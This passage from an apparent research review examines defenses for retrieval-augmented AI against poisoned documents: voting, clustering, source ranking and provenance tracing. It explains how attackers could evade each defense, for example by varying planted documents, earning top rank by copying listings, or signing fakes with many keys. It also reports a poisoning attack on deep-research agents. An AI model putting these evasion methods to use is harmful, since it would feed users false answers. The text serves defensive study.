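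Voting and clustering therefore have opposite weaknesses. Clustering misses a lone planted document because there is no group to find, but that document usually loses a vote. Ten similar documents can win the vote, but they form an obvious group. A system that used both defenses would limit the attacker, whose documents would have to be numerous enough to win and different enough to seem unrelated. Jung and colleagues tested the defenses one at a time, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

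CamoDocs attempts to make many documents that differ from one another, and the computing cost is small. Each document took about 3.2 minutes on one graphics card, so ten would cost about 54 cents at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour. The larger problem may be quality. One altered passage about a rock musician's album mentions Skype, Snapchat and PowerShell for no reason. A moderator or a search engine's spam filter could well reject such a page, which would lower p before TrustRAG ran.

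### Ranking sources by their records

Truth-discovery algorithms estimate each source's reliability from the same claims the attacker is manipulating. Maguluri and colleagues instead ranked sources by information outside the dispute. For the tweets, they used workers' scores on a separate qualification test. For the books, the top rank went to the 25 stores with the most listings, provided they wrote at least half of their authors' names surname first.

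The system trusts a claim from a top-ranked source over any number of claims from lower-ranked ones, so k\* is infinite against newcomers wherever a top-ranked source has given the right answer. Its accuracy stayed at 63.0% on the books with up to 10 colluding newcomers, and at 92.7% on the tweets with up to 20. With the largest coalitions, it did far better than any of the four truth-discovery algorithms.

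Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can first earn a top rank by passing the qualification test or publishing many ordinary book listings. After that, the ranking offers no protection. The bookstore rule looks particularly easy to satisfy because it measures the volume and formatting of listings, not their accuracy, so an attacker could copy another store's catalogue. The researchers suggest identity checks, signed statements from sources and removing ranks after abuse, which again require someone with authority to identify the source.

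The ranking system also has drawbacks when there is no large attack. With up to ten fakes on the tweets, it was slightly less accurate than CRH. It can't help with a question that no established source has answered. If the Ardmoor library appears only on two unranked blogs, one honest and one fake, the system can't tell which to trust because neither has a record.

### Tracing claims to their origins

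Bara argues that a system should track where the evidence behind each report came from. The report's text alone is the weakest kind of information about this. An authenticated list of the report's evidence roots is stronger, and a full history, which can show, for example, that an article draws only on reports the system already has, is stronger still. The system also needs an estimate of how closely the reports' errors are related, because even a complete history doesn't show how much a second reading of the same document is worth.

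With both, an AI system can discount reports that share an origin. Bara describes a 2026 method by Wu that groups such reports into one block and applies the same discount as the formula for the effective number of dependent reports. If the errors in a block have a correlation of 0.7, for example, two honest pages with separate origins would outweigh any number of fakes from one known origin. An attacker would have to invent more origins, not just publish more pages.

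Honest information about origins is hard to get. A digital signature can prove that a page came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher visited the town archive. An attacker can sign three invented documents with three keys, and a system that accepts anyone's key can't tell from the signatures that all three came from the same attacker, which is the problem Douceur described.

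A stricter system could put all pages without an authenticated origin into a single block, so that unauthenticated fakes could never outweigh two authenticated origins. But most web pages today have no authenticated origin, so thousands of honest pages would also count for little more than one. This rule would make sense for questions that official records or established publishers cover well. For the Ardmoor library, it might discard everything a search could find.

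### Honest sources that resemble fakes

News about a new event resembles an attack in that many articles appear at once, they repeat the same few facts, and some come from accounts with no history. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on 1,440 articles about invented news events, which no model could have remembered from training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, barely above the 3.3% that the model achieved with no documents. Jung and colleagues tried ten other settings, but none raised accuracy above 12.6%.

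The loss was much smaller on older, general-knowledge questions, where TrustRAG removed 12.8% of documents and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. The model could answer 37.2% of those questions from memory. A defense that barely lowers accuracy on familiar facts can therefore be close to useless for news, one of the main reasons to search the web.

Rules that favor established claims also handle corrections poorly. Maguluri and colleagues' system, which keeps the earlier of two equally ranked claims, scored zero on three sets of questions in which a later statement should replace an earlier one. Letting the later claim win would fix that, but an attacker could then win a tie just by publishing last.

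Voting hurts minority views because it protects the majority answer whether or not it is true. If eight of ten pages repeat an old mistake, three accurate new pages can't displace it, just as three fakes couldn't displace a true date. Comparing documents with the model's memory has a similar effect, since a historian who discovers that a well-known date is wrong will contradict both the other pages and the model.

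Excluding whole types of source is simpler, but it removes a lot of material. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping user-generated content blocked their attack on deep-research agents but made the reports worse. They cite an industry analysis of more than four billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited website across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity. They also tried lightweight software that looks for anomalies in the retrieved text and the finished reports, but it didn't reliably identify the planted material.

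A tool could treat new sources less harshly by showing their claims separately, with a note that nobody else has confirmed them. Readers would then still see claims from honest newcomers and early witnesses. They would also see claims from an attacker with a single page, but those claims would not appear to have the agreement of other sources.
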